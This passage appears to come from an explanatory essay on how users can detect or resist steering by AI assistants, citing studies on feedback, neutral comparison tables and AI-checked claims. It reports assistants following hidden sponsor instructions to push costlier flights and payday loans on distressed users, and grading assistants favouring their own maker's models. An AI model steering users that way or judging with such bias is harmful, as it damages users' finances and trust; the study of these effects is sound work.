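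People may also respond differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued against people's opinions on subjects such as the best time to exercise. People who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was human, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade an AI. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 study in which whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI made little difference to how much they were persuaded.

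### Experience, public tests and users' own tools

A system that many people use is also easier to test than a single human adviser. Anyone can ask it the same question thousands of times while changing one detail, as Betley and colleagues did, and publish the results for other users. Such tests could reveal a bias that the developer doesn't know about.

Such tests have limits. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can add hidden instructions that outside testers never see. A system may also answer differently in a real conversation than in a test. When Maier, Wong and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to split the lottery prize, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. With real users, its suggested donations averaged less than £37, because its suggestions reflected the users' own wishes.

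Experience can help users judge an AI assistant, but mainly when they find out what was true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who received feedback were persuaded less by an assistant with a poor record than by one with a good record. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. Receivers in the Harvard disclosure game also needed feedback to learn. But a good record also makes people more likely to believe the assistant when it later argues for a wrong answer. And feedback is rare for many questions that people ask AI systems, such as which book to read, because a reader never learns how much she would have enjoyed the book she didn't choose.

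Users can also change what the system tells them. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave AI travel assistants instructions that mentioned a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. Recommending the sponsored flight was clearly bad advice, but the study didn't test whether people would follow it.

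Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, in a request of about thirty tokens, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero. The table shows the user both prices, so she no longer has to guess what the assistant has left out.

The request works well when one option is plainly better on a feature that fits in a table. It would help less with books, where much depends on how the assistant describes them. It also doesn't solve the problem of harmful products. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the ten downloadable models promoted them to users in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers don't expect better knowledge of AI or price-comparison sites to prevent this.

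Users also have to think to ask for a table. More than three-quarters of the book readers who used the unlabelled persuading chatbot noticed no steering, so they would have had no particular reason to ask for one. Users who always ask for a table don't need to notice steering, but if many people did this, companies would have a reason to instruct their assistants to slant the tables too.

Another defence is to have one's own AI system check the seller's claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how well AI systems do this in games based on job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. One AI made claims, only some of which could be checked, and another had a limited budget for checking them. Models that were good at persuading were often worse at judging other systems' claims, so a user can't assume that a model that persuades well will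 also protect her from persuasion. The judging models did better when the researchers gave them a summary of strategies that had worked in earlier games.

The user's own AI may have undisclosed biases too. Betley and colleagues asked AI coding assistants to grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's assistant gave higher marks to answers attributed to an older Anthropic model than to those attributed to an OpenAI model. OpenAI's assistant did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the assistants to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's but not in OpenAI's. A buyer whose assistant comes from the same company as the seller's chatbot may therefore get a weaker check on the chatbot's claims than she expects.
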